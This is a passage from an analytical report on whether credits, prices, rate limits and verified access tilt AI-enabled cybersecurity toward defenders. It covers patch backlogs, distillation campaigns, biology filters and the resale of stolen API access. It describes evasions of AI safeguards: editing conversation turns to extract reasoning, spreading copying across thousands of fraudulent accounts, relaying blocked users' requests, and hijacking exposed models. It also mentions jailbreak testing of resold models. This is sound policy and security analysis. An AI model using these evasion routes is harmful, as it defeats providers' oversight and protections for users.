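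Both kinds of attack uncovered a real weakness that let one user access other users' data. Exploiting it took a sequence of five steps that AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed. One model found the sequence for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000.

AISI doesn't say what the staff time cost. If three engineers each worked for ten days at £500 a day (invented figures), their time would cost £15,000, and free credits would cut the total bill by about 6%. Staff time was also the constraint at the British government's hackathons, where models produced possible flaws faster than people could check them. The organisers found that careful planning and automatic filtering helped reduce the number of flaws to check.

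### From a report to a fix

Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and by May they were already struggling. Several told Anthropic they had very little spare capacity, and some asked it to slow down its reports so they had time to design patches. They were also dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated reports from others. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average.

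The backlog has grown since. Openwall (2026), a security site, recorded the dashboard's figures for 22 May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 fixes. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 fixes. The share of reported flaws with a known fix doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without a known fix tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over those five months Anthropic sent an average of 21 reports a day, and maintainers fixed about three. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent nothing more.

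The backlog probably looks worse than it is. Some of the reports are wrong or duplicate others. Many are recent, and by convention maintainers have 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes the details. Maintainers also sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic may not notice.

VulnCheck's gloomier figure of 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings understates how often reported flaws get fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) brought this comparison to the wider press. Most of the findings had never reached a maintainer, so nobody could have fixed them. The 217 are only the fixes marked in Anthropic's detailed public list, which lags behind its own dashboard. VulnCheck has traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic through other records.

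Anthropic is partly to blame for the confusion. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that something about the data looked "fishy" and that Anthropic would not release the details. In September, Garrity, who does VulnCheck's counting, found that the dashboard showed 421 fixes and the list showed 202. The dashboard's figure of one fix for every eight reports is the best available.

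A low repair rate undoes the long-run advantage that Garfinkel and Dafoe expected for defenders. In the example of a program with 100 flaws, if each side finds a given flaw with probability x and defenders fix only a share f of those they find, attackers can use a given flaw with probability x(1 − fx). If f is one in eight, attackers have 47 usable flaws on average when x is 50%, 80 when x is 90%, and 87 when x is 99%. At that repair rate, better searching by both sides helps only the attackers. The number of usable flaws starts to fall only when x passes 1/(2f), and because x can't exceed 100%, this requires defenders to fix more than half of the flaws they find.

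Volunteers fix an average of one in eight flaws that others report to them, but companies that repair their own code do much better. Mozilla fixed all 271 of its Firefox flaws. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, customers used an older model to help patch more than 2,100 flaws. They patched about 100 a day, some 30 times the rate for Anthropic's open-source reports. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies fixing their own code without having to wait for volunteers. It doesn't say how serious those flaws were or how many companies patched them, so the two rates are only roughly comparable.

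Less information is available about the Glasswing partners. By May they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, including about 400 at Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure. The October figures reported by The Hacker News add up to more than 33,000 serious flaws, including those from open-source scans. Those figures don't include the number of flaws fixed, even though the credits were meant to get flaws fixed.

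It is also unclear how much harm the fixes have prevented. VulnCheck knows of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 vulnerabilities it traced to Anthropic. Maintainers may have fixed the others in time, or attackers may never have bothered with them. The low count fits either explanation, but the credits prevented much harm only if the first is true.

### When nobody installs the fix

Anthropic warns that a fix released by a maintainer may not have reached many users, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes installation rates. Users without the fix are at greater risk once it is published, because attackers can study it to find the flaw. Crosley describes a test in which an Anthropic researcher gave GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model, the public details of a fix to the Chrome browser. The model produced a working series of exploits after eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human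 attention, at a cost of $20.40.

Everyone who installs such a fix is safer, but everyone who doesn't is in more danger. A credit that leads to a fix can therefore raise both ΔD and ΔA. For a browser that updates itself, ΔD is almost certainly larger. This is less obvious for software in a hospital or water plant, where machines have to run all day and installing a patch can mean shutting them down. IAPS thinks these operators need help working out which flaws attackers are likely to use, and need other protections for systems they can't patch. For example, disconnecting an old machine from the internet may protect it better than finding more flaws in it.

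### Credits, cash and staff time

Anthropic's $35 million Defender Advantage Fund is aimed at the backlog of work. According to the news site TNW (2026), it pays for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and patches in ways other projects can copy, and developing designs that rule out whole classes of attack. But the money still comes as Claude credits, SecurityWeek reports, and goes to organisations that help maintainers.

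Credits can pay for some of this work, because a model can both find a flaw and draft a patch. A person still has to check the draft. The Hacker News cites two security companies, 1Password and Veracode, which found that AI-written patches can introduce new risks. So credits for patching work best when someone already has the time and knowledge to review the results, as was the case at the companies using Claude Security.

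Cash could pay for an engineer to fix the flaws. Suppose an engineer costs $200,000 a year (an invented figure) and spends two full weeks on each flaw, which treats Anthropic's average time to a patch as working time. One engineer would fix 26 flaws a year. A foundation with $35 million in cash could pay for 175 engineers for a year, and they would fix about 4,550 flaws, slightly more than Anthropic's backlog of reports without a known fix.

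The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because a credit costs it less than its face value. If running the models costs half the list price, Anthropic could have spent the same amount as $17.5 million in cash, enough for about 2,275 fixes. It would also be hard to find 175 engineers who understand the code of 680 projects and have the maintainers' trust to change it. Even so, a quarter of the larger figure would exceed the number of fixes the programme has recorded so far. Anthropic's $4 million in donations, enough to pay for 20 such engineers, may lead to more repairs than a much larger sum in credits.

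Borrowed staff are probably more useful to a small utility than cash, because it would struggle to hire a security engineer at all. OpenAI's pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center is a step in this direction. OpenAI hasn't said how much of the $1 billion will pay for people, so outsiders can't tell whether training is a large or small part of the programme.

Bounties let sponsors pay only for results. But most reward whoever reports a flaw, and more reports add to the load on overworked maintainers. A sponsor could instead pay for accepted fixes and include a fee for the maintainer who reviews them. That would cost more per flaw than a scan, but fixing a flaw comes much closer to preventing harm than finding it does.

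OpenAI could test which kind of help works, because it asks organisations to apply for its credits and doesn't promise to fund them all. If it has more suitable applicants than it can serve at once, it could choose the first group by lottery, give half of them credits alone and the other half credits with an engineer, and compare both halves with the applicants still waiting. After six months, it would count the serious flaws that each organisation had patched or otherwise protected against.

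## Which harms can rate limits and usage caps reduce?

A limit can stop someone who would pay a higher price, but only if the harm they intend takes more use than the limit allows. Copying a whole model takes millions of requests, while getting a dangerous answer to a biology question may take one.

### How the limits work

Sellers usually limit both requests and tokens, and a customer who reaches either limit has to wait. In OpenAI's example, a customer who may send 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute has to stop after 20 tiny requests, even with almost all the tokens unused. The limits apply to a whole organisation, so its staff share them. Anthropic's allowance refills continuously up to a maximum, so a customer who sends nothing overnight cannot save the night's allowance for the morning.

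Both companies also cap monthly spending. The table shows OpenAI's tiers, with the token limits for GPT-6 Astra.

| OpenAI tier | Total purchases needed | Monthly ceiling | Tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | $5 | $500 | 1 million |
| Launch | $100 | $5,000 | 4 million |
| Grow | $500 | $200,000 | 40 million |

Spending $500 once therefore raises a customer's limit to $200,000 a month. At $10 per million input tokens, a customer sending the maximum 40 million tokens a minute would spend $400 a minute and reach that limit in just over eight hours. OpenAI advises customers who pass 1 million input tokens a minute to increase by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, going from 1 million to 40 million takes ten steps, or two and a half hours.

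Anthropic also looks at an account's history. New organisations may start in an "Evaluation" tier with lower limits than the standard ones, and their limits rise as they build up a record of use. Anthropic says the lower starting limits are part of how it prevents fraud and abuse.

Limits that rise with spending favour users with money. A criminal group that spends $500 gets higher limits as fast as a hospital that spends $500, and faster than a volunteer with no budget. Free credits may not solve this, because OpenAI bases its limits on purchases. A water utility with $500,000 in free credits could still start with a ceiling of $500 a month or less unless OpenAI raises it by hand. OpenAI presumably does so for organisations it wants to help, but its published tiers include no such exception.

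Verified defenders could get higher limits, as Ee and his co-authors proposed, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes any such limits. OpenAI tied even Daybreak Red's limits to spending at its August launch. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 and 5.1 an allowance separate from Fable's but on the same terms. A defender with access to Mythos and Fable can use both allowances, but gets no increase for doing defensive work. Anthropic negotiates limits with its largest customers, so some partners may have private arrangements, but that again helps those with big budgets.

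Giving defenders higher limits would require reliably verifying who they are. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists security research programmes, educational accounts and startup programmes among the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

### From application reviews to automatic tiers

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) suggested that companies could keep AI systems on their own servers and let customers use them remotely. A company could then ban malicious use in its terms of service and limit how fast customers use the systems, which might prevent some large-scale harms.

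OpenAI did roughly this with GPT-3, a language model that it began offering to selected developers in 2020. Developers had to describe their applications, and OpenAI reviewed each one before it could be opened to the public. OpenAI also capped how much each application could use the model, which limited the damage from a mistaken approval. It ended the waiting list for access in November 2021. A year later it stopped asking developers to register their applications and relied on monitoring instead.

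Automatic tiers have since replaced the individual limits, and monitoring software has replaced most of the reviews. In 2020 OpenAI asked what a developer wanted to do before deciding how much use to allow. An ordinary customer's limit now depends on payments, and nobody asks about the purpose, though people still review applications for the restricted security and biology models.

OpenAI has passed some of the old practice on to its customers by advising developers to cap how much each of their users can do in a day, week or month, and to consider manually reviewing anyone who exceeds the cap.

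### When a ceiling is safer than a price

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman compared fixing a price with fixing a quantity when a regulator must choose before knowing how people will respond. A fixed price leaves the amount of activity uncertain, while a fixed quantity makes it certain but may block activity worth far more than the harm it would have caused.

Suppose a rival company needs 3 million exchanges with a model to train a useful copy of it (these numbers are invented). The seller sets a price at which it expects the rival to buy 2.5 million. If the rival values the data more than the seller thought, it may buy 4.5 million and get its copy. A cap of 2.5 million would keep the rival below the 3 million it needs, however much it was willing to pay.

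A price works better than a cap when harm grows steadily with use. One more spam message does about as much damage as the one before, so it hardly matters if the total is somewhat higher than expected. A price also lets honest customers with valuable work pay to continue when a cap would turn them away.

Weitzman expressed this in a formula. Applied to AI use, the advantage of a price over a ceiling is:

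σ²(b − h) / 2b²

Here b is how quickly the value customers get from each extra unit falls as they use more, and h is how quickly the harm from each extra unit rises. The variance of demand, σ², measures how unsure the seller is about what customers will pay. If b is 1 and σ² is 4, a price has an advantage of 2 over a ceiling when each extra unit does the same harm (h = 0), but the ceiling has an advantage of 4 when the harm from each extra unit rises steeply (h = 3).

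Greater uncertainty makes the choice between prices and ceilings matter more, but doesn't change which is better. The uncertainty here is probably large, because nobody has measured how attackers respond to prices. That strengthens the case for ceilings where harm jumps after a certain amount of use, and the case against them where it doesn't.

Weitzman assumed that the regulator could control the total quantity. AI companies instead cap usage per account, so an attacker can get a higher total by using more accounts.

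### What a cap costs someone with many accounts

Suppose a job needs T tokens and the seller caps each account at C tokens a month. Finishing within the month takes T/C accounts, rounded up. If each account costs A to obtain, the cap adds A × T/C to the cost of the job.

This works out to A/C per token. For anyone who can get more accounts, a cap therefore only raises the price slightly, and it no longer guarantees a limit on use, which was its appeal. As a share of the token bill, the increase is the price of an account divided by the cap in dollars. With a $10 account and a $500 cap, it is 2%.

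An honest defender normally has one account and has to wait. To scan a codebase fifty times as large as the one in the earlier example, a model would read 4 billion tokens and write 100 million, which would cost $22,500 at the same invented prices. The next table compares a defender who wants to scan this code with an attacker who has the same goal but can buy accounts for $10 each.

| Monthly cap per account | Accounts the attacker needs | Extra cost to the attacker | Time the defender needs |
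|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 5 | $50 (0.2%) | 5 months |
| $500 | 45 | $450 (2%) | 45 months |
| $100 | 225 | $2,250 (10%) | 19 years |
| $10 | 2,250 | $22,500 (100%) | 188 years |

A cap low enough to double the attacker's costs would make the scan impossible for the defender. In practice, defenders don't wait that long, because they can pay to reach a higher tier. After buying $500 of credits from OpenAI, the defender could run the whole scan in one month, and at the top speed it would take less than two hours. But the attacker can move up the same way and then needs only one account.

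Low limits for new accounts are more effective against fraud. An attacker using a stolen card pays only for the account, not for the tokens. If an account costs $10 and allows $500 of use at list price, the attacker pays 2 cents per dollar of use. Cutting the starting limit to $50 raises that to 20 cents, and few legitimate new users would notice the lower limit in their first weeks.

### How much use each harm needs

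Evidence on how much attackers use AI comes mainly from the companies that catch them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Researchers have estimated costs for two other harms. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested deceptive e-mails written for individual recipients. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a prototype in which a language model runs an extortion attack from start to finish.

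| Harm | Use in a reported case or experiment | What a cap per account can do |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a model | 151 million exchanges in about three months | Force the copier to run thousands of accounts |
| Running fake dating profiles | 2.36 million messages in two weeks | Force the operator to run many accounts |
| Personalised phishing | About 3 cents a message | Add slightly to the cost |
| Drafting a plan for virus research | About an hour | Almost nothing |
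| One ransomware attack | 23,000 tokens | Almost nothing |

The 23,000 tokens in the last row cost less than a dollar, so even OpenAI's lowest paid tier would allow more than 500 such attacks a month. A single exploit can also be cheap. The Chrome exploits cost $20.40.

Slowing an attack is hard for the same reason. Anthropic describes an intruder who went from one stolen developer token, a kind of digital key, to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Defenders would be more likely to notice the same attack if it took three days. AISI's simulated network attack used up to 100 million tokens, so a limit of about 23,000 tokens a minute would be needed to stretch it over three days. That is less than a fortieth of the lowest paid limit for Astra, and it would make the model very slow for ordinary programming too.

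A token limit affects wide scanning only if a model has to read each target. One criminal in Anthropic's report downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used TruffleHog, a standard search tool that uses no tokens, to find passwords and keys left in the code. If a model did have to read each target, at the $1.22 per contract that Xiao and colleagues paid, reading all 9.4 million smart contracts in their original list would use up the $500 monthly caps of about 23,000 accounts. An attacker who first narrowed the list to 2,849 contracts, as the researchers did, would need seven accounts.

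### Phishing at three cents a message

Phishing messages trick people into revealing passwords or clicking harmful links. Personalised ones used to take time to research and write. Phishing Tackle, which sells security training, says criminals therefore kept them mostly for finance directors and system administrators, and sent everyone else a standard message.

Czybik and colleagues automated that labour with a system that started with only an e-mail address, collected information about its owner, and had a language model write a personalised message. They tested it on about 7,700 people. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of them work, reports that a personalised message cost about 3 cents and that personalising raised the click rate by a factor of 2.4.

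Writing the e-mails may cost even less. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) generated e-mails from public Instagram posts for 0.2 to 0.4 cents each, and 10 to 15 posts per person were enough. They didn't send the e-mails. BIFOLD's figure is probably higher because it includes the cost of finding information about people.

The messages are also persuasive. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, sent four kinds of phishing e-mail to 101 volunteers. Fully automated messages had a click rate of 54%, the same as messages by human experts, while ordinary scam e-mails had a rate of 12%. With so few people in each group, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 12% and 54% is too large to be due to chance.

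A million messages at 3 cents each cost $30,000. If each account is capped at $500 a month, sending them all in one month takes 60 accounts, which add $600 at $10 each. Suppose, using invented figures, that one message in 10,000 brings in $1,000, for a total of $100,000. The sender makes a profit of about $70,000. To remove that profit, the seller would have to force the sender to buy 7,000 accounts by lowering the cap to about $4 a month, which is too low for any business to build anything on.

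Even a cap that worked would prevent only part of the harm. An attacker who can't generate a million personalised messages can ask for one good text and send it to a million people. Without personalisation, the number of clicks would fall by about 58% on BIFOLD's figures. But attackers could avoid that loss by using open-source models, for which no seller can set a cap. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues also got personalised messages from such models.

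Scams that depend on conversation are harder to run from a template. In April 2026, Anthropic found a Chinese studio running more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played most of the people. In two weeks, more than 4,700 invented characters exchanged 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 users, an average of about 94 per user. The apps told users that everyone was human and charged them to keep chatting.

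A content filter is little help here because each conversation looked like ordinary role-play and showed neither the payments nor the deception. The total usage was suspicious, but the studio had spread it across many throwaway organisations. A cap on each organisation would have led the studio to create more of them. Anthropic had to link the accounts to see the total.

### Copying a model

Copying a model takes more use of it than any other harm in Anthropic's report. This is done by distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. AI companies legitimately distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic objects to competitors doing it covertly, partly because the original's safeguards don't carry over to the copy.

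Attackers can also use the copies. Before releasing GLM 5.3, the Chinese company Zhipu gave leading American models a series of hacking challenges and collected the answers. GLM-5.3-Flash, the model behind the Chrome exploits, is from the same family. Preventing one large copying campaign could do more good than preventing many individual attacks, because anyone can download the resulting model.

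In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, an average of fewer than 700 per account. By September it had attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July.

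For four of the campaigns, Anthropic gives enough detail to estimate how hard each account worked.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | 1 day | About 860 |
| Zhipu, collecting Claude's reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
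| Moonshot, passing on customers' requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |

Alibaba was mainly copying the Opus 4 models. Anthropic's lowest standard limit for these models is now 1,000 requests a minute, so a typical Alibaba account made fewer requests in a day than this limit allows in a minute. The comparison is rough, because some of the accounts may have been new or on subscriptions with other limits. But a cap that stopped Moonshot's accounts would have to allow fewer than six requests a day, and a programmer can easily make six in a morning.

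Limits still help indirectly, because a copier who has to run thousands of accounts leaves more traces. In February, identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing exposed DeepSeek's accounts. If each account has a 1% chance (an invented figure) of exposing the whole network, ten accounts carry a 10% risk and a hundred a 63% risk. But exposure does not always end the campaign. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

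Making each answer less useful to a copier seems to work better. Copiers most want Claude's full reasoning, which Claude now summarises. Since Fable 5.1, new API accounts also cannot edit earlier parts of a conversation, which copiers used to do to get Claude to reveal its reasoning. Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to models it considered less protected. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data copiers collect by around 90 to 99%.

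Such defences also make caps more effective. If each exchange is a tenth as useful to the copier, a copy of the same quality needs ten times as many exchanges, so T rises tenfold. With the same cap per account, the copier then needs ten times as many accounts. Honest customers keep the same limits, though they may miss reading the full reasoning.

### Biology

In biology, the amount of use is a poor indicator of danger. One person in Anthropic's report took about an hour to draft an entire grant application for research on poxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. Another, who worked on bird flu, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but a diligent student might send as many while writing a thesis.

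In Weitzman's terms, the harm rises so steeply that the only safe limit on an unknown user's most dangerous questions is zero. Companies enforce that limit with filters. The bird flu researcher could use only Anthropic's weakest models because filters on the stronger ones block this kind of work. Anthropic estimates that the weaker models gave mainly clerical help.

Filters fail when the same work can lead to a medicine or a poison. Two other researchers used Claude to redesign toxins, mostly with the stated aim of developing treatments such as painkillers. Anthropic's filter is meant to keep novices away from known biological weapons, so it let nearly all of this work through, as intended. Anthropic concluded that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users.

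Anthropic now sells Mythos 5.2 to life scientists who pass its Life Sciences Verification Program, at the same price that security teams pay. It keeps their conversations for 30 days by default to look for misuse. OpenAI also requires approval to use its biology model, GPT-6 Rosalind.

Providers have to verify the person asking the question, which is difficult when that person uses an intermediary. One platform in Anthropic's report served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists linked to civilian or military institutions in countries where Anthropic does not sell its services. The platform sent their requests through the United States and used a service that stored none of the content. After Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May 2026, the operator returned within days.

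Checking someone's employer is not enough either. The bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context, and would probably have passed a simple identity check. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The people running a verification programme would have to decide which of those projects to support, and token counts would not help them choose.

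## How far do stolen and resold accounts undo a price?

A high price deters only people who have to pay it. Some attackers buy resold access at a fraction of the list price, and others use stolen accounts and pay nothing. Most of what is known about this market comes from security vendors' reports on their own investigations, and all of these vendors sell protection against it.

### The size of the market

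Researchers first documented the theft of access to language models in May 2024. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026), an article from the security vendor Sysdig, reports that by early 2026 the theft had become a business, and people who wanted access no longer needed any technical skill because they could buy it from someone else.

Okta, a vendor of login software, spent several months investigating the sellers. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, reports that they sometimes offer 70% to 90% off standard subscription prices. One reseller accidentally revealed that it had 881 users, 872 of them active. It says it charges 5% to 15% of the official price per token, according to Okta's *Free tokens for sale*. A second reseller had fewer than 1,000 users. Okta adds that Chinese-language services appear to be more numerous and much larger.

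Unit 42, security vendor Palo Alto Networks' research and incident-response team, has handled cases in which thieves ran up nearly $1 million in charges before the victim stopped them. Okta mentions a bill of the same size, which may come from one of the same cases. Unit 42 says resale services can generate tens of millions of requests a day. For comparison, Alibaba's campaign to copy Claude peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

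*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports that the vendor Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions on its decoy AI servers between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. It links the attacks to a marketplace that sold access to more than 30 AI providers at 40% to 60% off. But the sessions were attempts on decoys, so they are weak evidence of how much access anyone sold. Also, by late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign that seemed to be looking for ways into companies' internal systems.

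Most buyers are probably not attackers. Unit 42 says many are developers who want cheap access. Willison, summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, describes the market as mostly Chinese. OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell their models in China, so some buyers there may care more about access than the discount.

Attackers do use the market, however. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. It said attackers' costs were falling largely because they could combine widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agency did not say how many attackers used resellers and how many used open-weight models. It added that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it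 had seen.

### What a discount does to a price rise

If a reseller offers a discount d on a list price p, the buyer's effective price is:

(1 − d) × p

At a discount of 80%, d is 0.8, and a model listed at $10 per million tokens costs the buyer $2. If the list price rises fivefold to $50, the buyer pays $10. An attacker who switches from an ordinary account to a reseller when the price rises therefore pays the same $10 as before.

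The table shows how far the seller would have to raise a $10 list price before such an attacker paid $10 again.

| Resale discount | Effective price at a $10 list price | List price at which the buyer pays $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5 | $20 |
| 70% | $3 | $33 |
| 80% | $2 | $50 |
| 90% | $1 | $100 |
| 95% | $0.50 | $200 |

Price increases this large would drive away defenders first. In the earlier break-even example, a price of $15 stopped an attacker who could afford $10 but not a company that could afford $25. If the attacker can buy at 80% off, the list price has to exceed $50 to stop them, but the company stops buying above $25.

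If the discount on resold access stays at 80%, a fivefold rise in the list price from $10 to $50 per million tokens raises the price for someone already buying resold access from $2 to $10. Whether the discount stays the same depends on what the reseller has to sell. A $100 credit buys 10 million tokens at the old list price but only 2 million at the new one, so a reseller who relies on credits has fewer tokens to sell and has to charge more for each. A stolen account with no spending limit provides as many tokens as before until somebody notices, so its reseller could keep charging $2, which would now be a 96% discount.

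Some attackers hijack AI models instead of buying access from a reseller. In October 2026 the security company Symantec described attackers who had built an AI agent that takes over other people's exposed models and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*). The victims pay for the computing, so the attackers pay nothing for it, whatever the list price.

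Resale also gives the lowest prices to people who are willing to break rules. OpenAI offers verified US government bodies 50% off Daybreak Blue, but Okta found discounts of 70% to 90% on the illicit market. A hospital can't responsibly buy there, because it would be breaking the AI company's terms and sending its code through a stranger's server.

### Higher prices make theft pay better

A higher list price also makes stolen access more valuable. A thief who sells 100 million tokens at 80% off earns $200 when the list price is $10 per million tokens and $1,000 when it is $50. Kirk says that across the market as a whole, the incentive to steal access rises with its cost.

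The account's owner gets the bill, which in this example rises from $1,000 to $5,000. Unit 42 says victims have very little recourse to recover the money and that the cost could bankrupt smaller businesses. Some of these victims are defenders, so a price meant to deter attackers can increase how much defenders lose to them.

A price rise may also bring resellers more customers, because some honest developers who could barely afford the old price will look for a cheaper source. If resellers then invest in better service, attackers benefit too.

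### Free credits as a reseller's stock

Resellers get much of their supply from promotional offers. The reseller with 872 active users said it relied on bonus credits, such as the $100 that Amazon's cloud service gives new customers. Another said it used startup credits, which can be large. Google offers AI startups up to $350,000, and Anthropic offers startups between $25,000 and $100,000. Free trials also attract abuse. At one AI video company that offered them, Okta counted more than 105,000 sign-up attempts that probably came from bots.

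Thieves or dishonest recipients could resell defenders' credits in the same way. If OpenAI's $1 billion were split equally, each organisation would get about $500,000 in usage, which could be sold at 80% off for $100,000. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* reports that an organisation that tests AI systems lost $600,000 in AI credits through one stolen key, a code that lets software use a paid account without a password.

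The resellers Okta describes relied on general offers to new customers and startups, which are easier to get than a place in a security programme. OpenAI and Anthropic check who applies for their defender credits, which should keep out most people who apply only to resell.

Even substantial leakage might not cancel the benefit of a large programme. Suppose resellers obtained 2% of OpenAI's $1 billion and attackers bought 5% of the resold tokens (both percentages are invented). Attackers would get usage with a list value of $1 million, or 0.1% of the programme's total. Defenders would get far more, but attackers could still do harm with that amount, since a working exploit can cost about $20.

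### What the buyer actually gets

Resold access is cheap partly because buyers often don't get what they paid for. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial sellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. Between September and December 2025, they tested 24 endpoints, covering eight models at each of three sellers. They compared each endpoint's answers to a set of questions with those of known models.

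At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the answers looked like those of a different model from the one advertised. Two sellers advertised GPT-5, for instance, but the answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. When the researchers tested the method on models they had set up themselves, it was right 96% of the time and wrongly flagged 3% of the endpoints that served the advertised model. At that rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than one in a set of 24 such endpoints on average.

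Getting the right model did not guarantee good results. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity check at all three sellers, but it scored about 37% on a medical exam through them, compared with 84% through Google. The researchers suspect the sellers had cut its reasoning to save money.

If a buyer gets the advertised model only a fraction r of the time, and any other model is useless to them, the price of useful tokens becomes:

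(1 − d) × p / r

In the audit, 13 of 24 endpoints passed the identity check, so r is about 0.54. At a list price of $10 per million tokens and a discount of 80%, useful tokens would cost $3.69 per million instead of $2, which is still 63% below the list price. Unreliability would cancel the whole discount only if the buyer got the right model at most one time in five.

This probably overstates the loss on short tasks, where a weaker model may be good enough, and understates it on long ones. An attacker who unknowingly received GLM-5.2, which stalled about a third of the way through AISI's simulated network attack, would have paid for many tokens without getting the database. But attackers can often tell when an exploit fails and can then try another seller.

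The audit's findings also may not apply to the sellers Okta investigated, because the three sellers it covered did not all offer discounts. One charged the full list price for the supposed GPT-5, and another charged 9% above list price for a model that looked like a cheap substitute. A higher price did not predict better answers, so buyers couldn't protect themselves by paying more.

Sellers also disappear. Four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results, cutting customers off in the middle of their work. AI companies can also shut down the underlying accounts at any time. Some sellers try to reassure buyers with round-the-clock support and money-back guarantees, according to Gizmodo's *There’s a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins*, but buyers have little recourse if a seller breaks its promises. One vendor offered Okta a $40 account that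 would supposedly become a paid membership after the trial. The offer was a fraud, and a criminal forum had already banned the vendor for cheating customers.

Buyers also give up their privacy, because a reseller can read every request they send. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* reports that resellers collect customers' prompts and the models' answers and sell them as training data. Careful criminals and state hackers may not want a stranger to have a record of their attacks. But Kirk notes that attacks run through stolen accounts are much harder to trace, and some attackers may value that more than the discount.

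### Are the restricted models for sale?

The evidence of resale so far concerns models that anyone can buy. Okta lists the models offered by two resellers in the summer of 2026. One sold Opus 4.8, 4.7 and 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, all from Anthropic. The other sold three of those and an OpenAI coding model. Neither list included Mythos or OpenAI's Cyber models, but both also lacked Fable, which had been on public sale since June.

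This doesn't prove that nobody resells restricted models. A thief with access to Mythos might keep it secret or sell it privately to a few buyers, since an advertisement would alert Anthropic. But resellers would find such access much harder to supply, because they depend on replacing accounts as they lose them, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives access to these models through an automatic free trial.

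Approval also limits what a thief can do with an ordinary company's account. Morin reports that thieves have tried to switch on models that the victim had never enabled. In a case that the security company Fortinet investigated, hackers used a leaked administrator key for an Amazon cloud account to subscribe to paid AI models (Ahmed, 2026, *Hackers Hijack AWS Account to Run Paid AI Models in LLMjacking Attack*). That works for models on general sale, but cloud customers need Anthropic's approval to use Mythos, so the thief would have to find a victim that already had approval.

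The number of stolen logins grows as companies approve more defenders. At the default limit of 25 users each, the roughly 200 Glasswing organisations could give up to 5,000 people access. If malware stole a working login from one in 1,000 of them each year (an invented rate), thieves would get five logins, or about 50 if there were ten times as many users. They could use each login until somebody noticed, and even a few hours might be enough to find and exploit a serious flaw.

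Resold access to public models is still useful to attackers. Opus 4.6, one of the resold models, found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. But when a reseller passes requests to Anthropic, the buyer avoids the official price and is still subject to Anthropic's filters. A reseller that secretly substitutes an open-weight model may avoid the filters, but the buyer gets a weaker model. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tried to trick the models into giving harmful answers, the resold versions were sometimes more compliant than the official ones and sometimes less.

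Resale therefore weakens filters and verified access less than it weakens prices. A company that relies on price to keep attackers away from a public model has little protection left once they find a reseller. If it relies on approval instead, attackers have to compromise an approved user.

### Raising the thief's costs

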